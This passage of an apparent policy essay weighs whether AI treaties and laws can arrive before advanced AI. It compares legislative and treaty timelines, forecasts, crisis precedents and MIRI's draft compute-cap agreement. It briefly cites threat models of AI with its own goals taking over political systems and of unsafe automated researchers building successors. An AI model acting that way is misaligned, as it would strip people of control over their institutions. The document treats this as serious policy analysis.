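| Entry into force to effective controls | unclear | 2 years, to the start of enforcement in August 2026 |

California adopted its law two years and four months after the danger became salient, and the EU took just over a year. The EU's figure makes it look faster than it was, because the Commission had already spent two years on the bill when the extinction statement came out. Congress took nine years after Hiroshima to create a licensing system for reactors, which is a fairer comparison than the treaties because no rival government had to agree.

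It is hard to say when controls on AI became effective, for the same reason as with the asbestos rules. Several leading developers had published safety policies before SB 53 required them, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. SB 53 made this a legal duty, with fines of up to $1 million, but nobody has yet shown that it changed how a company builds or tests its models. The case that controls are effective is stronger in the EU, where the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine their developers.

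### Slow statutes and fast orders in Washington

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI, dating from January 2020 to January 2026. Several enacted documents took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and the longest example took 664 days. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 less than 100 days apart, and warns that laws written for old risks may miss new ones.

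The paper's examples are a poor guide to how long a serious AI law would take. The provision that took 664 days created a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, with AI as one possible topic. Another, which took 445 days, was about AI training for government purchasing staff, and a third, which took 435, was part of a law against human trafficking. AI was hardly the reason for any delay, and advances in AI do not make a flood forecasting fellowship out of date. The paper gives no average. Bills in Congress also expire after two years, so 664 days is close to the longest time the method could have recorded.

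Only 38 of the study's 684 documents mention the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and ten of those describe measures against it in any detail. AI with dangerous capabilities appears in 123 documents, 40 of them in detail. The study leaves out state laws and general laws that also apply to AI. An AI model classified the documents, but the gap between mentioning a danger and doing something about it would remain even if a fair number of the classifications were wrong.

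Two federal proposals in 2026 were more ambitious. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set a computing threshold for the most powerful systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), that the bill would cover systems people already use.

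Congress has passed neither, and the Sanders bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses. Casar has named a narrower goal for the new term, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

American presidents and agencies have acted much faster with powers they already had. On 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. If Congress had written the requirement into a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

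The newest example is a rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department now requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to such companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The department issued it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect first and revise after comments. Export control law exempts the department from the usual duty to consult beforehand, which often takes other agencies years.

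However, the chip rule was also slow to arrive. The department's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered shipments to China but not remote use, and that gap stayed open for just over four years. Existing authority let the department draft the rule and bring it into force faster, but did not make officials decide to act any sooner. The rule also aims to keep computing power from a rival, which wins support in Washington more easily than restraining American companies does.

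### Talks at the United Nations

The UN has created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel that would write reports to inform governments, and a regular dialogue between governments. Chesterman, who had worked on a report for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. In February 2026, 17 months after the leaders' agreement, it appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

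Governments have spent much longer discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2009 academics founded a committee to campaign for controls. In 2013 a UN human rights investigator called for a moratorium, and in 2014 diplomats took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

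The UN arms convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said that the existing laws of war were enough. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour, though JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. The conference decided by consensus, so a majority that size could not overrule either the United States or Russia.

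Delegates instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "international instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

Trager's point about military value also applies here, because armies already use increasingly autonomous weapons and find them useful. Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy with its cause. If the experts finish on time, they will have a draft about 15 years after the call for a moratorium, and governments will still have to decide whether to make it binding.

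## Whether forecasts of advanced AI leave enough time

A delay as long as the one over autonomous weapons might do little harm, or it might make a treaty on the most advanced AI pointless, depending on how soon that AI arrives. Forecasts of its arrival differ by more than twenty years. A new treaty between the United States and China would almost certainly come too late if the shortest forecasts are right, but if the longest are right, governments have time to try again after a failed first attempt.

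### The test

A rule arrives in time if:

wait for salience + negotiation + ratification + start of effective controls < available time

The available time for a rule is the time left before AI advances so far that the rule would no longer reduce the risk it was meant to reduce. It differs from rule to rule. A ban on training a dangerous model has to work before somebody trains one, whereas a rule against biased hiring software is useful for as long as employers use such software.

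The first term also depends on the rule. Ordinary attention to the issue was enough for California to require safety plans, but a treaty that stops companies from training their most powerful models would need what Guest calls a "risk awareness moment", when extreme measures become possible.

If that moment came in December 2026, Guest's timeline of four years of negotiation and six months to entry into force would put a treaty in force by mid-2031. The Bristol AI Safety Centre's 2023 follow-up to Guest's work allows another 6 to 12 months to get inspections running, so controls would start between the end of 2031 and the middle of 2032. This would be fast by historical standards. Of the four main cases, only the Biological Weapons Convention went from salience to an adopted text in under five years, and it had no inspections to set up.

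### What forecasters expect

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give the earliest dates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The research group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses human ability during 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expects advanced AI soon, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The most distant dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a poll of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

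| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
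| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

The gap comes partly from different definitions, but the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel's milestone is demanding, because the AI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and do at least 90% of the useful tasks in each job. The panel also had to forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after its release. But Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and such AI would be at least as capable as the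 panel's milestone requires.

Even the panel's answers imply a substantial chance of an early date. The median expert gave the milestone an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance within 13 years.

The panel has also been too cautious about near-term progress. It forecast AI results on a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities by how long the same software tasks take human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take those experts 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

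In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to give the panel's dates less weight, though doing well on software tests is some way from replacing professionals in every office job.

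The AI Futures Project's forecast has a different weakness, which is that its dates change a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed, but less than three months later they brought them forward sharply.

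The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have found anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Their methods now give arrival dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they concede that the modelling may contain errors.

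In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses another of METR's findings, that nothing yet seems likely to stop the acceleration. But he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck.

By contrast, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded a month earlier that Google's laboratory had seen "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no clear speed-up of the whole process of developing new AI. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Both findings could be correct, because the companies may use AI differently. If Anthropic is the exception, 2027 looks too early for the industry, but a treaty on dangerous training runs would still have to be ready for the first company to reach that point.

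### A worked example

Guest estimated that negotiations would take about four years from a risk awareness moment, with a 90% chance of taking between two and eight. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fits this estimate well. Under it, negotiations are as likely to take two years or less as eight years or more.

P(signed within t years) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42)

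Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The spread of 0.42 is ln 2 divided by 1.645, because 5% of the curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. For three years, ln(3/4) is −0.29. Dividing that by 0.42 gives about −0.68, and 25% of the curve lies below that value.

| Years after a risk awareness moment | Chance of signature, if serious talks take place and eventually succeed |
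|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | just over 98% |

Nobody knows how much time is available, so the weights below spread the probability over several possibilities. They are illustrative and are not anyone's forecast. Two years represents the short forecasts and is rather generous, since Lifland's group and Legg both think their milestones could easily arrive before 2028. Twenty years represents the expert panel, and five years is an intermediate case.

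| Available time | Illustrative weight | Chance of signature in time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| 5 years | 25% | 70% | 17.5 points |
| 20 years | 25% | almost 100% | 25 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **45%** |

The 45% applies only if serious talks take place. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, which lowers the overall chance of a treaty to 18%. The two-year case contributes almost nothing to either figure, so most of the chance of a treaty depends on the short forecasts being wrong.

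The example also assumes that the risk awareness moment has already come and that a signature is enough. Both assumptions are optimistic:

| Change to the example | If serious talks take place | After the 40% chance of serious talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% |
| The risk awareness moment is a year away, or controls start a year after signature | 38% | 15% |
| Both of these | 31% | 12% |
| Ratification takes 2.5 years, the average in Korula's study for treaties on the atmosphere | 28% | 11% |
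| Weights of 80%, 10% and 10% | 21% | 8% |
| Weights of 20%, 30% and 50% | 72% | 29% |

No amount of extra time can raise the last column above 40%, because the calculation allows for the possibility that governments may never hold serious talks. That limit is probably too pessimistic for the twenty-year case, because it covers only one attempt. Governments with twenty years could make another, as they did on nuclear weapons after the Baruch Plan failed.

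The calculation also assumes that the speed of AI progress does not affect the speed of diplomacy. Very rapid progress might frighten leaders into starting talks sooner, which would make a timely agreement slightly more likely in the two-year case. It might equally convince each government that it was about to win, and so make it less willing to negotiate. American officials in 1946 saw little reason to give up their lead in atomic weapons.

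### The 2023 estimate

The Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer the same question for Guest's agreement, which would ban dangerous training runs. Inspectors would visit data centres and read logs recorded by the chips, and members would keep advanced chips from countries outside the agreement. The Centre's best guess was at least a 40% chance of putting the agreement into effect while it was still useful.

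The Centre described three ways the agreement could become useless. First, controlling chips would achieve nothing if AI stopped needing large numbers of them, which the Centre considered 20–40% likely. Second, AI with its own goals might take over political systems, probably within a year of *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable of raising world economic growth above 20% a year. Third, the economy might come to depend on AI so heavily that restricting it would be ruinous. The Centre thought it 60–80% likely that this dependence would come before transformative AI, perhaps two years before.

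The third danger has the tightest deadline. If controls start in about 2032 and have to come before the economy is too dependent on AI, there is enough time only if transformative AI arrives in about 2034 or later. The review of forecasts that the Centre used has a median of 2045, which leaves enough time in more than half of cases. On the AI Futures Project's dates, it would already be too late to start.

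The Centre's 40% is an estimate of whether there is enough time, so it should be compared with the worked example's 45%, which does not yet allow for talks that never begin. The two figures are close mostly by chance. The Centre was sceptical of short forecasts, while the example gives a short forecast half the weight but assumes that the risk awareness moment has already happened.

The Centre also gave a 60% chance (range 48–72%) that a risk awareness moment would occur among policymakers by 2026, a prediction that is now due. It expected senior American legislators to receive direct advice about extinction, incidents to expose dangerous behaviour by AI, new models to improve greatly, and more influential people to call for measures such as a moratorium.

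Most of these signs have appeared. Models have improved greatly, and Claude Mythos Preview raised fears about cyberattacks. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which lists five things he says AI legislation should include. Congress also has a bill from Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI development.

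But one subcommittee hearing and a bill that is about to expire are weak evidence that extreme measures have become possible. The Trump administration has rejected even compulsory licensing, a far milder step than a ban on training runs, and China has no law on the most advanced AI systems. The forecast was right about the signs but probably wrong about when extreme measures would become possible. Nobody can judge it conclusively, because Guest's definition does not include a test for when that has happened.

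### Objections to the test

The wait may have begun years ago. In 2023 the Centre estimated a 44% chance that American policymakers were already having a risk awareness moment. For China, it gave 54% in one place and 57% in another. If the wait began with the extinction statement of May 2023, three and a half years have passed, and the lognormal formula gives a 64% chance of a signed treaty within the next two years, instead of 5%.

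That figure is far too hopeful. Guest's four years include the negotiations, and the United States and China have not begun negotiating limits on training. Agreements since 1945 have taken an average of 2.9 years from the first written proposal, so a treaty by the end of 2028 would require a proposal very soon and unusually quick negotiations. The safety institutes, voluntary commitments and some relevant expertise that have emerged since 2023 could shorten the negotiations, much as the Vienna meetings helped the ozone negotiators, but the years since 2023 should not count as time spent negotiating.

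A stronger objection is that governments may not need a treaty between the great powers. If a state bill like California's SB 53 were introduced in January 2027, it could be in force by January 2028, soon enough even for the shortest case in the example. But a law that stopped companies from training certain models would meet much more resistance than SB 53 did, and it would not bind companies in other countries.

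How much that matters depends on how easily others can catch up. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that training the most advanced models costs so much that only a few organisations can do it, while copying and using existing systems is much cheaper. A national rule could therefore slow the leaders without controlling what happens to models that already exist. Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. So a national law could gain time, and could gain more if it also required better security.

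Governments could also negotiate a narrower agreement. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* argues for starting talks on the most harmful military uses of AI, but concedes that China and Russia will probably refuse in the short run, as critics expect. Such an agreement would address only part of the danger because it would not restrict the training of powerful models.

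The test is also too strict for rules that remain useful after AI reaches a milestone. Five countries already had nuclear weapons when governments signed the NPT, and the treaty still helped to limit the spread of those weapons. If an AI treaty would remain useful for three years after the milestone, the 45% in the worked example rises to 84% and the 18% to 34%, a larger improvement than any of the other changes produces.

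Whether those three years are available depends on the danger. A treaty on AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons could still prevent harm if it came long after the technology. There are much less likely to be three years to prevent people from losing control of AI. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers in 2027 and see a good chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028, only months later. They think companies are not on track to make automated researchers safe, and that letting unsafe ones develop their successors would be extremely dangerous. If they are right, a rule on training has to be working before the first automated researcher exists.

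### Whether past treaties are a fair comparison

Dasdan points out that governments agreed to the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons after armies had used these weapons, so they could learn from the attacks. Controls on the most dangerous AI would have to start between the first credible evidence of a dangerous ability and its deployment. Dasdan conjectures that this period will be shorter than the historical delays.

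He calls it a conjecture because it compares finished treaties with a period that has not yet ended. He adds that general forecasts cannot settle the question. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Neither survey asked how long governments would have between a warning and the danger itself.

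Visible harm helps bring about binding rules but is not essential. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had shown what was causing the ozone hole, and the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed them there. But the ozone negotiators had tested chemistry to support their case, and the superpowers lost little by giving up orbital weapons. Companies and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from advanced AI, so they will probably demand stronger evidence before they give it up.

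Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in eight respects, and rates AI as harder to control in most of them. He gives most weight to the fact that armies and businesses use the same AI, so limiting military AI could also hold back a country's economy. The ratings are his own judgement, and he does not convert them into years, but they suggest that Guest's four-year figure, which comes from past agreements, could be too short.

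Other critics doubt that nuclear history is relevant at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics usually object that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, software is hard to inspect, and AI changes faster than institutions can respond. They also say governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

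The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks some of these contrasts rely on a simplified history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich argues that even after the shock of Hiroshima, several leaders believed they could not stop the spread of the bomb. The line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology was not obvious either, so governments had to negotiate it. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where that line lay.

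Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds. She argues that it gives researchers a vocabulary for great-power rivalry and cautionary examples of failed plans, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, but forecasting how long a treaty will take does require some resemblance, so her defence does not extend to Guest's estimate. She also repeats the warning that historians have only one nuclear age to study and cannot see how else it might have gone, which applies directly to that estimate.

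The nuclear cases have half the weight in Guest's average. Leaving them out and using only his two broader groups of agreements lowers the average from 4.5 years to about 3.1. If 3.1 years replaces four as the midpoint of the worked example, with the same relative spread, the result rises from 45% to about 55%, or from 18% to 22% after allowing for talks that never begin. The chance of a signature within two years rises from 5% to 15%.

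## What has shortened the delay, and what might shorten it for AI

After a disaster, governments have sometimes passed a law or agreed a treaty within months. In most of those cases, somebody had already written much of the text, or the new rules required little of the countries that had to accept them. Several groups now want to prepare AI rules in advance. Their proposals could save time on drafting and enforcement, but they cannot make the United States and China willing to negotiate.

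### What governments had ready

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it two days later, after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the accident, members of the IAEA adopted two treaties. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a country to warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The other sets out how countries request and provide help.

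Experts from 62 countries drafted both texts in five weeks, according to *Multilateral conventions* (Watanabe, 1987). They could work from earlier agreements and guidelines, so much of their job was to turn existing advice into obligations. Four Nordic countries had signed an agreement on mutual help in 1963, and the IAEA had circulated model agreements in 1967. The IAEA had also published guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. On 21 May 1986, its board told the drafters to take both sets of guidelines into account (IAEA, 1986).

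Both Cold War blocs also wanted a treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, called for one on 5 May, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system nine days later.

The notification treaty needed the consent of only three countries, which could give it simply by signing. Three did so on the first day, and the treaty entered into force thirty days later. Other treaties under the same agency took far longer. According to Watanabe, a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft took from 1979 to 1987 to enter into force, and one on liability for nuclear damage took from 1963 to 1977.

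The speed left some gaps. The IAEA's report on the drafting meeting lists several competing proposals about which accidents to cover. The final text did not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily. *Chernobyl*, a note in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, recommended an amendment to cover lesser incidents as well as accidents.

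Neither treaty made any reactor safer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries regulate their plants, was not ready until June 1994 and entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Most governments considered reactor safety a national matter, and they did not ask the IAEA to prepare a treaty on it until 1991. Under the convention, members report on their own plants and question one another about the reports, but they did not agree to inspections or penalties.

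The American drug law of 1962 also relied on earlier work. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, but other senators had weakened it by the summer of 1962. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy signed a stronger version of the bill on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

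The main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. Thalidomide was unsafe, and a 1938 law had already let Kelsey refuse it. Public alarm about safety got a bill passed that was largely about effectiveness, because that was the bill already before Congress. The agency then had to check whether thousands of older drugs worked, a task that lasted into the 1980s.

In 2008, Congress passed a bank rescue law 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September. Treasury officials had sketched an emergency plan in April. The law let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion and left most of the details to officials, who soon switched from buying banks' bad assets to buying shares in the banks.

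Rules to prevent another crisis took much longer. In December 2010 the Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree common standards, published the main text of Basel III, which requires banks to hold more capital against losses. The committee had existed since 1974 and its standards need no ratification, but it phased the new ones in over years to avoid a sharp cut in lending. The committee finished the last part in 2017, and the European Union applied most of that part only from 2025.

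### The shock that failed to produce a treaty

Many people who want AI rules expect a crisis to bring them about. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding global rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible at present, but that a crisis could create an opening. However, it also examines COVID-19, which killed more than seven million people by official counts and led to very little new international law.

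The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. Its members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot sign it yet, because the adopting resolution opens it for signature only after members adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products made from them ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

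Members were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but they extended the deadline by up to a year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). Several countries, especially in Africa, want guaranteed access to the vaccines and treatments that result from any pathogen data they share. South Africa's delegate told the assembly that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". European countries with large drug industries say compulsory sharing would discourage research.

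Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a September session ended without consensus and that some delegates saw no reason to rush. On 13 November, members again promised to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on the pandemic, said in May that the agreement could be two to three years from entering into force. That would be eight or nine years after the emergency began.

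| Shock | What already existed | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Two treaties on warning and help: 5 months to adopted text | Convention on Nuclear Safety: over 8 years to adopted text |
| Thalidomide in the American press, July 1962 | A bill introduced in 1961 | Drug law: under 3 months to enactment | Review of older drugs: into the 1980s |
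| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | A Treasury plan; the Basel Committee | Rescue law: 18 days to enactment | Basel III: 2 years 3 months to main text, then a long phase-in |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | The WHO and its health regulations | Amended health regulations: 4 years 4 months to adopted text | Pandemic Agreement: over 5 years to adopted text, not yet open for signature |

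The Chatham House paper attributes the contrast between 2008 and COVID-19 to four conditions. In 2008, the crisis hurt every major economy at once, experts understood its causes, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act. During the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus came from and who was to blame, and the WHO had no enforcement power.

The emphasis on institutions is less convincing for the treaties. The IAEA could not enforce reactor safety in 1986 either, and the WHO already had binding health regulations when the pandemic began. The main difference was in what the members wanted. After Chernobyl, every country stood to gain from an early warning, and promising to give one required little of them. The pathogen annex divides countries that have vaccine makers from countries that don't, and a longer emergency would not have removed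 that conflict.

The paper also slightly understates what the pandemic produced. In June 2024 the WHO's members agreed to amend the health regulations to create a new alert level for pandemics, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments still took longer than the Chernobyl treaties.

An AI accident could resemble either case. If it frightened every government equally, a treaty on reporting incidents might follow quickly. Limits on training powerful models would cost the two countries with the strongest AI industries the most, and each would worry that the other might cheat. Each might also blame the other for the accident, as governments did over COVID-19.

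### Legal devices that save time

Lawyers have found several ways to shorten or skip the steps between a finished text and working controls.

**Provisional application** lets countries follow a treaty before it enters into force. Negotiators allow this in a clause of the treaty or agree to it separately. A government then declares that it will apply all or part of the treaty while its parliament considers ratification. It can usually stop by announcing that it does not intend to join. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed world trade after the Second World War, never formally entered into force. Countries applied it provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. The Chernobyl notification treaty also has a clause allowing provisional application.

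Provisional application could remove most of the wait for an AI treaty's ratification. But some constitutions require parliament's approval before a government can apply a treaty that changes domestic law, and rules for private AI companies would often change domestic law.

**Executive agreements** do not need the two-thirds vote in the US Senate that treaties require. The president can make some using existing powers, and others with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missile launchers were an agreement of the second kind. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed them in May 1972, Congress approved them in September, and they entered into force in October.

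Agreements that a president makes alone are also easier to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A rival government deciding whether to give up a dangerous technology would want more assurance that the United States would keep to the agreement.

**Delegated powers** let an agency write or change rules when a danger appears or changes, without a new law, within limits the legislature has already set. The November 2026 rule on AI chips relied on such powers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that the EU AI Act, Biden's order on AI and California's vetoed SB 1047 all assigned an official body to revise the computing threshold.

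Treaties can delegate too, as the Montreal Protocol does with its adjustments. The WHO's regulations instead bind every member to an amendment adopted by the health assembly unless that member rejects it by a deadline. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments, so they do not apply to it.

**Automatic triggers** go further, because nobody has to decide to act when the time comes. Legislators choose a measure, set a threshold and specify what happens above it. Bank regulators, for example, now score the largest banks on how much damage their failure could do. According to Chatham House, a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision, new planning requirements and a higher capital charge.

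Most proposed triggers for AI use the amount of computing that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, the computing needed after *t* years would be:

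C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in just over four. If the computing needed fell to a sixth each year, which is closer to more recent estimates, the model would take 10²² in about two and a half years. An unrevised threshold would therefore let through models as capable as the ones it was meant to stop.

### Ready-made texts and crisis powers

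In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments should prepare AI treaties they can adopt quickly after a crisis. Countries should agree in advance on a treaty's purpose and main duties, including roughly how to enforce them. The rest should come in separate parts, so that negotiators can pick those that fit the crisis. Existing bodies should be ready to carry out the rules.

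The main precedent cited for drafting a treaty in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. It supports the idea less well than suggested. An American-led draft probably sped up the final bargaining, but countries had been discussing amendments of this kind since 2009, and the draft sat unused for about seven years while governments made up their minds.

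Treaty texts for AI also exist already. Miotti and Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft modelled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, researchers wrote it without the governments that would have to sign, so it does not meet Chatham House's first condition. The experts who drafted the Chernobyl treaties could use guidelines that an intergovernmental agency had published, but nothing comparable exists for limits on AI training.

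The paper also proposes giving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in responding to crises and the money to do it. Governments would decide beforehand which events trigger emergency powers. If one of those events occurred, they could demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, with courts and public reporting to prevent abuse. Direct lines between officials in rival countries would help them avoid misreading an accident as an attack.

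These powers would shorten the last stage, between a rule and its effects. They need no treaty, so a single country could adopt them now. International bodies could prepare some procedures themselves. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its plans to cover market shocks that AI causes.

The plan does little to shorten the wait before a crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues call it second-best. It would suit a danger that causes a survivable accident first. If people cannot recover from the first serious failure, the prepared treaty would never be used.

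### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably wipe out humanity. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

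The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is a very low ceiling, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips of the H100 type (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because the computing needed to train a model is falling, as described above.

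The draft agreement includes several of the mechanisms for acting quickly. A technical body could change thresholds and definitions unless the United States or China vetoed it. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains that in an emergency, the body's director could change a key threshold immediately, for up to thirty days. A country accused of breaking the rules would have five days to respond.

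MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path:

1. The two countries promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on power grids, and begin tracking chips.
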